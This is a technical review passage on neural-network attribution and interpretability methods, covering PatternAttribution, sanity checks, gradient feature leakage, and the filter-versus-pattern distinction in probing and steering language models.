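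They describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence, which would make it incompatible with completeness too, but this isn't true of the property that the shift experiments test. Integrated gradients with each pixel's average as the baseline satisfies completeness and is invariant to every constant shift, yet it violates weak dependence for the same reason as in their example. The theorem shows only that a complete map can't depend on the local weights and bias alone, not that it has to depend on the encoding.

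### Changing the units instead

The shift experiments favour gradients over gradient times input. A different harmless re-encoding reverses this verdict. Multiply each feature by a positive constant $c_i$, and divide the first-layer weights attached to it by the same constant:

$$\tilde x_i = c_i x_i, \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{c_i}, \qquad \tilde w^T \tilde x = w^T x.$$

Every unit computes the same value as before, with no change to any bias. By the chain rule, the gradient at feature $i$ becomes $g_i/c_i$. The constant cancels in gradient times input, since $(g_i/c_i)(c_i x_i) = g_i x_i$. It also cancels in PatternAttribution if one refits the patterns, because the covariance of feature $i$ with the output grows by a factor of $c_i$:

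$$\tilde a_i = c_i a_i, \qquad \tilde w_i\,\tilde a_i = w_i a_i.$$

Suppose the unit has weights $(2, -1)$ and input $(0.5, 0.2)$. If we express the first feature in measurement units a tenth as large, the input becomes $(5, 0.2)$ and the weights become $(0.2, -1)$. The feature with the larger gradient magnitude changes from the first to the second, while gradient times input remains $(1.0, -0.2)$.

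If every feature is scaled by the same constant, as when pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the gradient shrinks equally everywhere and its map looks the same after rescaling for display. But people often divide each feature by its own standard deviation, which makes the constants differ.

| Method | Constant added to each feature | Each feature multiplied by its own constant |
|---|---|---|
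| Gradient, Guided Backprop | Same | Different |
| Gradient times input, LRP's z-rule | Different | Same |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different | Same |
| Integrated gradients, baseline re-encoded with the data | Same | Same |
| PatternAttribution, original patterns kept | Same | Different |
| PatternAttribution, ReLU patterns refitted | Different | Same |
| PatternAttribution, linear patterns refitted | Same | Same |

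PatternAttribution with its usual ReLU patterns passes the shift test only if the patterns stay fixed, and fixed patterns become wrong when the units change.

A gradient should change when the units of its input change. A derivative with respect to temperature is the change in score per degree, and a Fahrenheit degree is smaller than a Celsius degree, so the derivative per Fahrenheit degree should be smaller. PatternNet's output should change too, because it estimates the signal in the units of the data. Attributions, however, divide up the model's output, whose units have not changed, so it is reasonable to expect them to stay the same. A single rule that every map must stay the same under any input change that doesn't affect the model's output would therefore count correct behavior in gradients as a fault.

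No method can be reliable under all possible transformations if a transformation may mix features, though Kindermans and colleagues hoped that later research would find methods or reference points that are. In the two-feature example from the PatternNet paper, the model subtracts the second feature from the first, and gradient times input gives $(2.5, -2)$ for the input $(2.5, 2)$. If we replace the two features with their difference, 0.5, and their sum, 4.5, the equivalent model has weights $(1, 0)$, and gradient times input gives $(0.5, 0)$. The model's output hasn't changed, but there is no longer a suppressor variable, because the new first feature already has the distractor removed. The two maps score different features, so they can't be compared feature by feature.

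### Passing without explaining anything

Input-shift invariance rules out only one kind of dependence, on shifts of the input, and a method can satisfy it by ignoring the input altogether. A program that returns the same picture for every image and every network is input invariant. An edge detector that doesn't use the network also passes the test for a uniform shift, because adding a constant to an image doesn't move its edges.

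The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input. PatternAttribution on a linear model uses the input only to compute the output, so in the two-feature example $(2.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, which produce the same output, receive the same map. This is the intended result, since the two inputs differ only in the distractor. But the method would also pass the shift test with the wrong pattern, as long as the pattern stayed fixed.

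Insensitivity to biases helps gradients pass the input-shift test, but it can also be a weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret consider the network $f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_0 x + b_0) + b_1$. Its gradient does not depend on $b_1$, and small changes to $b_0$ usually don't change it either, yet both biases affect the output. In the shift test, the change in the biases compensates for a shift in the data, so a method that is unaffected by the bias change gives the right result. If the biases change without a compensating shift in the data, the same method fails to reflect a real difference between two models.

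A method can even satisfy input-shift invariance while crediting features that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi examined a variant of the Shapley value that needs no baseline. When only some features are known, it averages the model's output over the training examples that match the known values. These examples shift along with the input, so the method always satisfies affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi applied it to a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes, using data on 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the method gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An unused feature can get credit because knowing its value narrows the set of matching patients, which changes the average. Such scores could mislead someone checking whether a model relies on a patient's sex, even though shifting the inputs doesn't change them.

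### Later versions of the test

ML Anthology's list of papers accepted at ICLR 2018 includes the PatternNet paper but not the shift paper. The shift paper's test still became a metric in the Quantus toolkit.

For the simplest methods, the metric's result is predictable without running it. Gradients always pass, and gradient times input fails wherever the gradient isn't zero, whatever the network has learned. A benchmark that averages this result with other metrics raises the score for gradients by the same amount on every model. The metric is more useful for checking a whole explanation pipeline, because it can detect a baseline that someone set to zero without considering how the data are encoded.

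Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar (2023) developed a related requirement in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. They consider a single network whose predictions stay the same under a group of symmetries, such as moving an image sideways or renumbering the nodes of a graph. If the object moves and the prediction doesn't change, a map of pixel scores should move with the object. Both inputs go to the same network, so the objection about comparing two different networks doesn't apply. A non-uniform map that ignores the input, such as a fixed picture of a cat, would fail this test because it wouldn't move with the object.

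## Does PatternAttribution explain the network's decision?

The input-shift test keeps the model's outputs the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that changes the model by replacing its trained weights with random ones. If a map explains why the network classified an image as a bird, this replacement should change the map. Two of the researchers, Adebayo and Kim, had also worked on the shift paper.

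### Randomising the network

The main version of the test randomises the network's weights one layer after another, from the output layer down, and computes a new map after each step. A second version randomises a single layer and leaves the others unchanged. A third retrains the network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using rank correlations and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when the images are identical.

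Gradient maps changed when the network's layers were randomized, as they should. Guided Backprop's maps barely changed, even when most of the network was random. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like Guided Backprop's, so a map that looks sensible may show nothing about the model.

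This experiment did not include PatternAttribution, which is awkward to test this way. Its patterns depend on the weights, so a randomised network needs new ones. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, left it out of their randomisation test for that reason. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied methods that replace the gradient's backward rule with their own. They found that nearly all of these methods, including PatternAttribution, produce maps that barely depend on the network's last layers.

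### How the last layers can drop out of a map

For most of these methods, the backward pass is a chain of matrix multiplications. It starts with a vector $v$ that picks out the class to be explained, and multiplies it by one matrix per layer:

$$r = A_1 A_2 \cdots A_n v.$$

Suppose the product of the lower layers' matrices, $C$, has rank 1, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector $c$. Then $C = c\gamma^T$ for some vector $\gamma$, and

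$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v).$$

The bracketed term is a single number, so every vector passed down from the layer above gives the same map up to scale and sign. Software usually rescales maps for display, and then they can differ only in sign.

Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1. The proof covers the $z^+$-rule, which deep Taylor decomposition uses for layers that follow a ReLU. This rule divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions only. The columns of the first matrix, $A_1$, span a cone. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a non-negative combination of those columns, so it lies inside the cone, and each further matrix narrows the cone.

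For example, suppose every layer has the matrix $\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$, and the starting vector is $(1, 0)$ for a cat and $(0, 1)$ for a dog.

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 6 | (0.501, 0.499) | (0.499, 0.501) | 0.999996 |

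After three layers, the starting vector $(1, -2)$ gives $(-0.44, -0.56)$, which is almost the same map with its sign reversed.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. It applies to infinitely long products, whereas VGG-16 has 16 weight layers. But in simulations, products of non-negative matrices with VGG-16's dimensions converged exponentially and reached the limit of the computer's precision after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each one mixes only neighbouring positions.

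Gradients don't converge in this way because their matrices contain entries of both signs, which keeps the columns from aligning. DeepLIFT, which passes down differences between a unit's activation and its activation at a reference input, also avoids convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the lack of interaction causes the convergence.

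### Why patterns line up

Patterns can have negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply to PatternNet. The argument there starts from Haufe and colleagues' formula, which for a single unit reads

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^T\Sigma_x w}.$$

Power iteration finds the direction in which the inputs vary most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by their covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ and rescaling it. Each step stretches the vector most along the directions with the highest variance, so almost any starting vector turns towards the same direction. A pattern is the result of a single step that starts from the weights.

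Suppose two units share two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1, and their weights are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The weights are at right angles, but the patterns are $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.8, -0.2)$, only 28 degrees apart.

A single step need not go far, however. In the two-feature example with equal variances, the weights $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.23 with the direction of greatest variance, while the pattern $(1, 0)$, which is still exactly the signal, has a cosine of 0.85. How closely a real network's patterns line up therefore has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues did this for VGG-16 by computing the singular values of each layer's pattern matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. In almost all layers, the largest singular value was more than 6 times the second largest. If the most stretched directions of successive layers matched perfectly, five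 such layers would raise the ratio above 7,000.

The derivation takes every average over active inputs, which makes the pattern a true covariance. The published ReLU formula adds a multiple of the average active input. In the higher layers, that average has no negative entries and is probably similar for many units, so the extra term should make the patterns even more similar.

The alignment comes from fitting each unit separately. Haufe and colleagues' formula for several outputs would remove it. For the two units above, the formula gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, -0.5)$, which are at right angles again.

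PatternAttribution multiplies each pattern by the weights, entry by entry. Sixt and colleagues couldn't prove that it converges, because known results about such products were too weak, but there are reasons to expect that it does. In the example, the products $(1, 1) \odot (0.8, 0.2)$ and $(1, -1) \odot (0.8, -0.2)$ both equal $(0.8, 0.2)$, so the two units become indistinguishable after one layer. When the inputs are uncorrelated, each entry is, up to scale, a squared weight times a variance, so it can't be negative. Correlated inputs allow negative entries, but each unit's entries still sum to 1, so the positive ones outweigh them. In the simulations, products with small enough negative entries also converged.

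Sixt and colleagues measured the ratio between the first two singular values in the network itself and found it considerably larger for PatternAttribution's matrices than for the plain weights. When they also accounted for how neighbouring layers fit together, the ratio fell for the plain weights but rose in some layers for PatternAttribution.

### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, with 200 validation images. One test compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a class chosen at random. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. PatternAttribution is one of the methods that converge, so its maps for the two classes were nearly identical.

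The randomisation test split the methods into the same two groups. In one illustration, PatternAttribution's map kept its structure but switched sign when the last layer of VGG-16 was randomised. This result is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't mention refitting the patterns to the random weights.

The third test avoids that difficulty by leaving the network and its patterns intact. It replaces the vector passing down through a chosen layer with random numbers, repeats this with different random numbers, and measures the cosine similarity between the results at each layer below. The test used five random vectors per image, giving 1,000 paths. Every method except DeepLIFT and LRP's z-rule reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although an LRP variant that gives negative relevance a large weight converged less strongly on VGG-16. PatternNet was among the fastest to converge, while PatternAttribution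 converged more slowly but still exponentially.

Sixt and colleagues note that PatternNet is meant to recover the signal, so converging on a single direction may be desirable if the signal has only one. This is only a partial defence, because the signal for an elephant should differ from the signal for a teapot. Kindermans and colleagues saw the resemblance between PatternNet's pictures and the original photographs as a strength, but a method that reconstructed the photograph for every class would produce such pictures too. Sixt and colleagues also caution that the explanation of why PatternAttribution converges relies on a single set of pattern matrices. Patterns fitted to another network might align less closely.

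The maps still vary from image to image, since different images activate different units. That may be enough for some purposes. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features predict the disease and little in the image is evidence against it.

### Good scores without the class

Erasing the patches that PatternAttribution ranks highest lowers the network's confidence effectively, which is surprising if its maps hardly depend on the class. Schulz and colleagues ran a stricter version of that test on VGG-16. They erased patches once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and used the area between the two confidence curves as the score. They also measured what share of the top-ranked pixels fell inside the object's bounding box, on images where the box covers less than a third of the picture.

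| Method | Erasing 8 × 8 patches | Erasing 14 × 14 patches | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |
| LRP, $z^+$-rule | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.397 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.404 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.399 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.326 | 0.362 | 0.393 |
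| Random order | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |

The information bottleneck, their own method, adds noise inside the network and learns how much each region can receive before the classification gets worse. They tuned its settings on the erasing test, which gave it an advantage there, but it also led by a wide margin on the box test. PatternAttribution performs about as well as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, neither of which learns anything from data.

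The $z^+$-rule, Guided Backprop and PatternAttribution all fail the class test, yet they score at least as well on the erasing test as the two gradient-averaging methods that pass it. Most ImageNet photographs are labelled with one object. A map that outlines this object for every class will score well, so the erasing test can't detect the failure.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Müller and several other inventors of LRP, found a similar conflict in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* but drew the opposite conclusion, that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. They proved that uninformative noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps have no correlation, and gradient maps are noisy. They also argued that some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is correct. If the lower layers don't respond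 to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can make the lake relevant. In a ResNet, skip connections carry so much of the signal that randomising one layer can leave the class scores largely intact.

These are good reasons not to prefer a method for having a lower SSIM. But they explain only why maps should remain partly similar, not why they should be nearly identical for different classes in an intact network, so they don't defend PatternAttribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still applies the test to VGG-16, but only as a complement to other measures because of the shortcomings Binder and colleagues identified.

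### Brain recordings and text

The iNNvestigate library made both pattern methods easy to try. Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) used it on EEG recordings in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*. The 88 participants, 40 of them autistic, looked at faces showing one of four emotions, and a convolutional network learned to identify the emotion from each person's recordings. It was right 86 per cent of the time for the non-autistic group and 93 per cent for the autistic group.

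Mayor-Torres and colleagues evaluated the maps by removing the points with the highest scores, retraining the network and measuring how much accuracy it lost. Without retraining, the network might fail merely because the altered data look strange. For comparison, they also removed random points and, separately, whole slices of one channel, ranked by the same map. With PatternNet, the loss of accuracy never differed significantly from the loss after random removal. At the higher removal rates it differed only from the loss after removing slices, and at a rate of 0.7 removing individual points reduced accuracy more. With PatternAttribution, removing slices reduced accuracy more than removing points at a rate of 0.5. The best method varied with the settings, and the researchers recommended a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, because it is the easiest to implement. They averaged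 the maps over the four emotions before removing anything, so the experiment couldn't show whether a map depended on the emotion.

Harbecke and colleagues applied PatternAttribution to Amazon reviews, but this test was also unlikely to expose the problem. Their network had few layers, which limits convergence, and only two classes. Evidence for a positive review is evidence against a negative one, so a map would look right even if only its sign could change between classes.

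Schwarzenberg and Castle's hybrid averages PatternAttribution's backward pass over many inputs, so it may have the same weakness. They left the randomisation test to later work.

### The theory behind the root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined how well that theory supports the methods built on it, including PatternAttribution. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is the same. They tested this on a small untrained network with 1,000 random inputs. Under one common rule, only 38.7 per cent of root points had the same gradient as the input, though the theory requires all of them to. At 13.85 per cent of root points, the network's output was the same as at the input, so the change from root point to input explained none of the output.

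In deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind PatternAttribution, the attribution map provably depends on how the root points respond to changes in the input. If they stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point. If they move with the input, the result depends on how they move, and a suitable choice can justify any map. PatternAttribution's root point, $x - a_+w^Tx$, moves with the input. The theory is therefore compatible with the learned patterns but gives no reason to prefer them to another direction. The case for them must rest on the signal-distractor argument, which concerns one unit at a time.

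The same study shows how a map can highlight the right object without explaining the answer. Leila Arras and colleagues had defended the $z^+$-rule by showing that it highlighted the object each question was about in a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 maps. Computing the map for a wrong answer didn't visibly change it, but changing the question moved the highlights. The question enters the network below its final layers, so it can affect the map even when those layers don't.

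### Use in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have counted how many people still use PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Researchers still cite the paper that introduced them, for example in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) and in *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes an attribution method based on game theory. These citations show that the methods are still known, but not that anyone relies on them to explain a model.

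## Do gradients and learned directions in deep networks follow the signal?

Kindermans and colleagues measured units in VGG-16 one at a time and found that the weights in the higher layers are a poor guide to the signal. This finding may not hold for gradient maps, which combine the weights along every active path through the network, so later researchers tested those maps directly. Others applied the argument to the activations inside networks, where people look for directions that represent a concept such as truth.

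### Which pixels can a new network learn from?

Gradient maps rest on the assumption that pixels with larger derivatives matter more. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption by training a network, ranking each image's pixels by the size of their derivatives, and making two new datasets. They kept the top $k$ per cent of each image's pixels in one dataset and the bottom $k$ per cent in the other, and set the rest to zero. They trained a fresh network on each dataset and subtracted the accuracy of the network trained on the bottom pixels from that of the network trained on the top pixels. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average. As in the EEG tests, retraining keeps the unnatural look of the altered data from lowering accuracy by itself.

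They ran the test on networks with ordinary training and on networks with adversarial training. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. This produces a robust network, meaning one whose output hardly changes when the image changes slightly.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
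|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive and larger |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Fully connected | No better than random for most $k$ | Positive |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Mostly positive |
| Photographs (ImageNet-10) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Mostly positive |

A negative difference means that the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. On house numbers with $k = 10$, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than ordinary ones on this measure, and stronger adversarial training widened the difference on all four datasets.

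Shah and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test. It measures what a new network can learn from the retained pixels, and nobody knows which pixels the original network used. They therefore built a dataset in which those pixels are known.

### A digit that can appear in two places

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same square pattern of lines in every image. The digit is on top in half the images. Networks classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly, and blanking the square pattern almost never changed a prediction, so they evidently relied on the digit. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

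When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted the digit. They concluded that an image's gradient map shows where the signal lies in other images as well as in that image, and called this feature leakage.

Feature leakage is a different problem from cancelling distractors. Suppose a label $y$ is 1 or −1 and the input is $(y, 0)$ or $(0, y)$ with equal probability. A linear model with weights $(1, 1)$ always outputs $y$. Its gradient is $(1, 1)$ even when the second feature is empty, and there is no distractor to cancel. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because changing the empty feature would change the output.

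Learning a pattern doesn't help here. Each feature's covariance with $y$ is half the variance of $y$, so the pattern is $(0.5, 0.5)$. At the input $(1, 0)$, PatternAttribution returns $(0.5, 0.5)$, while gradient times input returns the correct $(1, 0)$. The quality measure $\rho$ is still perfect, because the residual has no correlation with the output. The covariance formula assumes that the signal points in the same direction in every input, and an object whose position varies between images violates this assumption.

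A nonlinear network could avoid leakage by having a different gradient for each position of the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that ordinary training need not produce such a network. In their simplified data, the signal occupies one of the first $d/2$ blocks of the input, and every other block contains at most weak noise. They showed that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, one of the widest-margin classifiers has a gradient that is the same size on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero on the rest. Earlier work had shown that training leads to a widest-margin classifier if it converges. An experiment with ten single-number blocks and 10,000 hidden units agreed with the theorem, while the gradients of an adversarially trained version of the same network picked out the block that contained the signal.

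In this dataset the gradient ignores blocks that never contain signal. The noise is independent from block to block, so no block can be a suppressor variable.

### Why do robust networks have better gradients?

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the advantage of robust networks using their own definitions of signal and distractor. For each image, they take the smallest mask that leaves the pixels outside it statistically independent of the class. The pixels inside the mask are the signal and those outside are the distractor. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

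They then consider the Bayes optimal classifier, which computes the true probability of each class, and state that its gradient is zero on the distractor. The proof starts from

$$\nabla_x \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y{=}j).$$

If the distractor's entries in $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$ are the same for every class, the sum averages identical terms, so it equals the first term and the two cancel.

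But independence from the class doesn't make these entries the same. In the two-feature example, the second feature is independent of $y$, which makes it a distractor under this definition, yet the optimal weights are $(1, -1)$ because the second feature does contain information about $y$ once the first is known. The proof also requires the distractor to be independent of the signal pixels within each class. That may be roughly true of a cat on a random background, but it is false whenever a shared disturbance, such as uneven lighting, affects both the distractor and the signal pixels.

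The same gap appears in the paper's claim that a linear model must give a feature uncorrelated with the label a weight of zero to minimise the squared error. If $y$ and $\varepsilon$ both have variance 1, the best model that ignores the second feature has a mean squared error of 0.5, while the model with weights $(1, -1)$ has an error of zero.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. Srinivas and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate 128 directions in which each CIFAR-10 image can change and stay realistic. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers with several methods that promote robustness, at many strengths. Moderate robustness made the classifiers less sensitive to unrealistic changes and left their sensitivity to realistic ones about the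 same. The classifiers' gradients also became more like those of a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images. With too much robustness, the classifiers became insensitive to realistic changes too, their accuracy fell, and their gradients became less like the diffusion model's.

A realistic change can be a change of background, so this experiment doesn't separate signal from distractor. A smaller experiment by Srinivas and colleagues does. They placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to one or the other. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. However, the letter was the same in every image and shared no noise with the digit, so it was of no use for cancelling noise.

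For linear models, one can calculate what robustness does to a suppressor. Training on inputs with added noise is equivalent to a penalty $\lambda$ on squared weights, and the best weights are then

$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}[x, y].$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the weights turn towards the signal direction, as they do when the data contain more independent noise. In the two-feature example with both variances equal to 1, the weights are proportional to $(1, -1/(1+\lambda))$.

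| Penalty $\lambda$ | Direction of the weights | Correlation of the output with $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.89 |
| 9 | (1, −0.1) | 0.74 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.71 |

Because the model stops cancelling the distractor, its weights follow the signal more closely and its accuracy falls. This would fit the results for robust image classifiers, but neither paper tested whether suppressors contribute to those results.

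### Two directions for one concept

A linear probe is a linear classifier that someone trains on a network's internal activations to detect a concept. For linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to build such a classifier, one can write down both the filter and the pattern. Suppose that the concept is present in half of the examples. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations with and without it, $\Delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ their difference, and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of the activations within each class. The filter is

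$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta.$$

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. To find the pattern, multiply the filter by the total covariance, which also includes the variation between the classes and equals $\Sigma_W + \tfrac14\Delta\Delta^T$:

$$\Sigma_x w = \Delta + \tfrac14\,\Delta\,\big(\Delta^T\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\big) = \big(1 + \tfrac14\,\Delta^T\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\big)\,\Delta.$$

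The last bracket is a single number, so the pattern is proportional to the difference of class means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, November 2026) and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) both give this result and credit the distinction to Haufe and colleagues.

A probe's weights are therefore the best way to tell whether the concept is present, while the difference of means is how the activations change, on average, when it is. Testing whether a model's output depends on a concept requires the difference of means. If the concept moves the activations by $v$ and the rest of the model is linear with weights $u$, the output changes by $u^Tv$. As Fel and colleagues point out, $u^Tv$ can still take any value when the output is insensitive to the filter's direction. Their argument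 assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples, since a pattern can't separate things that occur together.

### Concept activation vectors

In image classifiers, a concept activation vector is a direction that represents a concept. Researchers usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) used the pattern instead of the weights, citing both Haufe and colleagues and the PatternNet paper.

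These vectors can be used to test whether a concept influences a model, by taking the derivative of the output along the vector. Suppose a model computes $x_1 - x_2$ and a concept raises both features equally, so it has no influence on the output. The pattern points along $(1, 1)$, and the derivative along it is correctly zero. The filter also depends on the distractor. It is close to $(0, 1)$, giving a derivative near −1, if most of the unrelated variation is in the first feature, and close to $(1, 0)$, giving a derivative near 1, if most is in the second. Using the filter could therefore make a concept with no influence appear to have a negative or positive one.

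Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, so that they could compare the activations for the same image with and without a known concept. On this dataset and two others, the pattern was closer than the filter to the change that the concept caused in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. This is not surprising, since the average of such changes is itself a difference of means. The filter was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

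A harder test is whether the pattern helps to stop a network from relying on spurious features. The researchers fine-tuned each network with a penalty on the derivative along the concept vector, then used LRP to measure the share of relevance that still fell on the timestamp, or on band-aids already in the photographs.

| Network | Artefact | Before | Four kinds of filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
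| VGG-16 | Timestamp | 0.62 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16 | Band-aid | 0.51 | 0.43–0.50 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18 | Timestamp | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18 | Band-aid | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The advantage is large on VGG-16 and small or absent on the two newer designs. But when every test image had a timestamp, the pattern raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73, while the best filter reached only 0.60. The pattern also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. On X-rays of children's hands with altered brightness, three of the four filters gave ResNet-18 a higher accuracy than the pattern did, and the fourth tied with it. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for tasks that only require detecting a concept.

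Fel and colleagues at Goodfire used a similar penalty on pictures of birds in which the background was perfectly correlated with the type of bird. They estimated the background's direction from birds pasted onto both backgrounds, so that background and bird varied independently. Results improved steadily as they moved the penalised direction from the filter towards the pattern.

### Reading and steering language models

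Researchers also change what a language model writes by adding directions to its activations, which is called steering. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction of truth in LLaMA-2 models using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. They noticed that logistic regression finds a different direction when another feature's direction overlaps with that of truth, and proposed using the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements instead. They also noted that multiplying this difference by the inverse covariance gives linear discriminant analysis. Mathematically, this is the distinction between filter and pattern, but they don't cite Haufe and colleagues.

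They added each direction to the activations for false statements and measured how far this moved the model toward treating them as true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is the model's confidence in true statements. With directions learned from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 on the 13-billion-parameter model and the logistic weights scored 0.13. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference of means scored 0.58 and the logistic weights 0.55, but the logistic weights did better at making the model treat true statements as false, scoring 0.99 against 0.89.

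Part of the gap on the smaller model may come from the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same score, on that vector's own probe, as the average true statement. For the logistic weights, the scaled vector is the projection of the difference of means onto the weights, which is shorter than the difference itself unless the two are parallel. If their cosine is 0.3, the shift is 0.3 times as long as the difference.

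*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by choosing the best steering strength for each method separately. On 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, the difference of means and a linear probe detected concepts almost equally well, scoring 0.942 and 0.940, where 1 is perfect. At steering, the difference of means scored 0.239 out of 2 and the probe 0.098. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored much higher, at 0.894. The main text does not explain these results in terms of filters and patterns. The detection scores may be so close because each concept had only 144 training examples, too few to estimate the covariance that gives a filter its advantage.

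The benchmark also included sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions without labels. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the activations. Fel and colleagues identify the first as a filter and the second as a pattern. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 on steering, worse than the difference of means, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

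*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* cites Haufe and colleagues to justify building directions from means rather than probe weights. Turning one activation vector towards such a direction raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 reasoning tasks from 46 to 85 per cent. This is weak evidence for preferring patterns to filters, because the researchers built a separate direction for each question from activations already known to lead to the right answer. Averaging the directions over a whole task removed the gain.

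The algebra doesn't imply that the difference of means should steer better. If the later layers were a linear model with weights $(1, -1)$, a push of length 1 along those weights would change the output by 1.41, while a push of the same length along the pattern $(1, 0)$ would change it by 1. Which direction works better depends on how the later layers respond and how much else the push disturbs.

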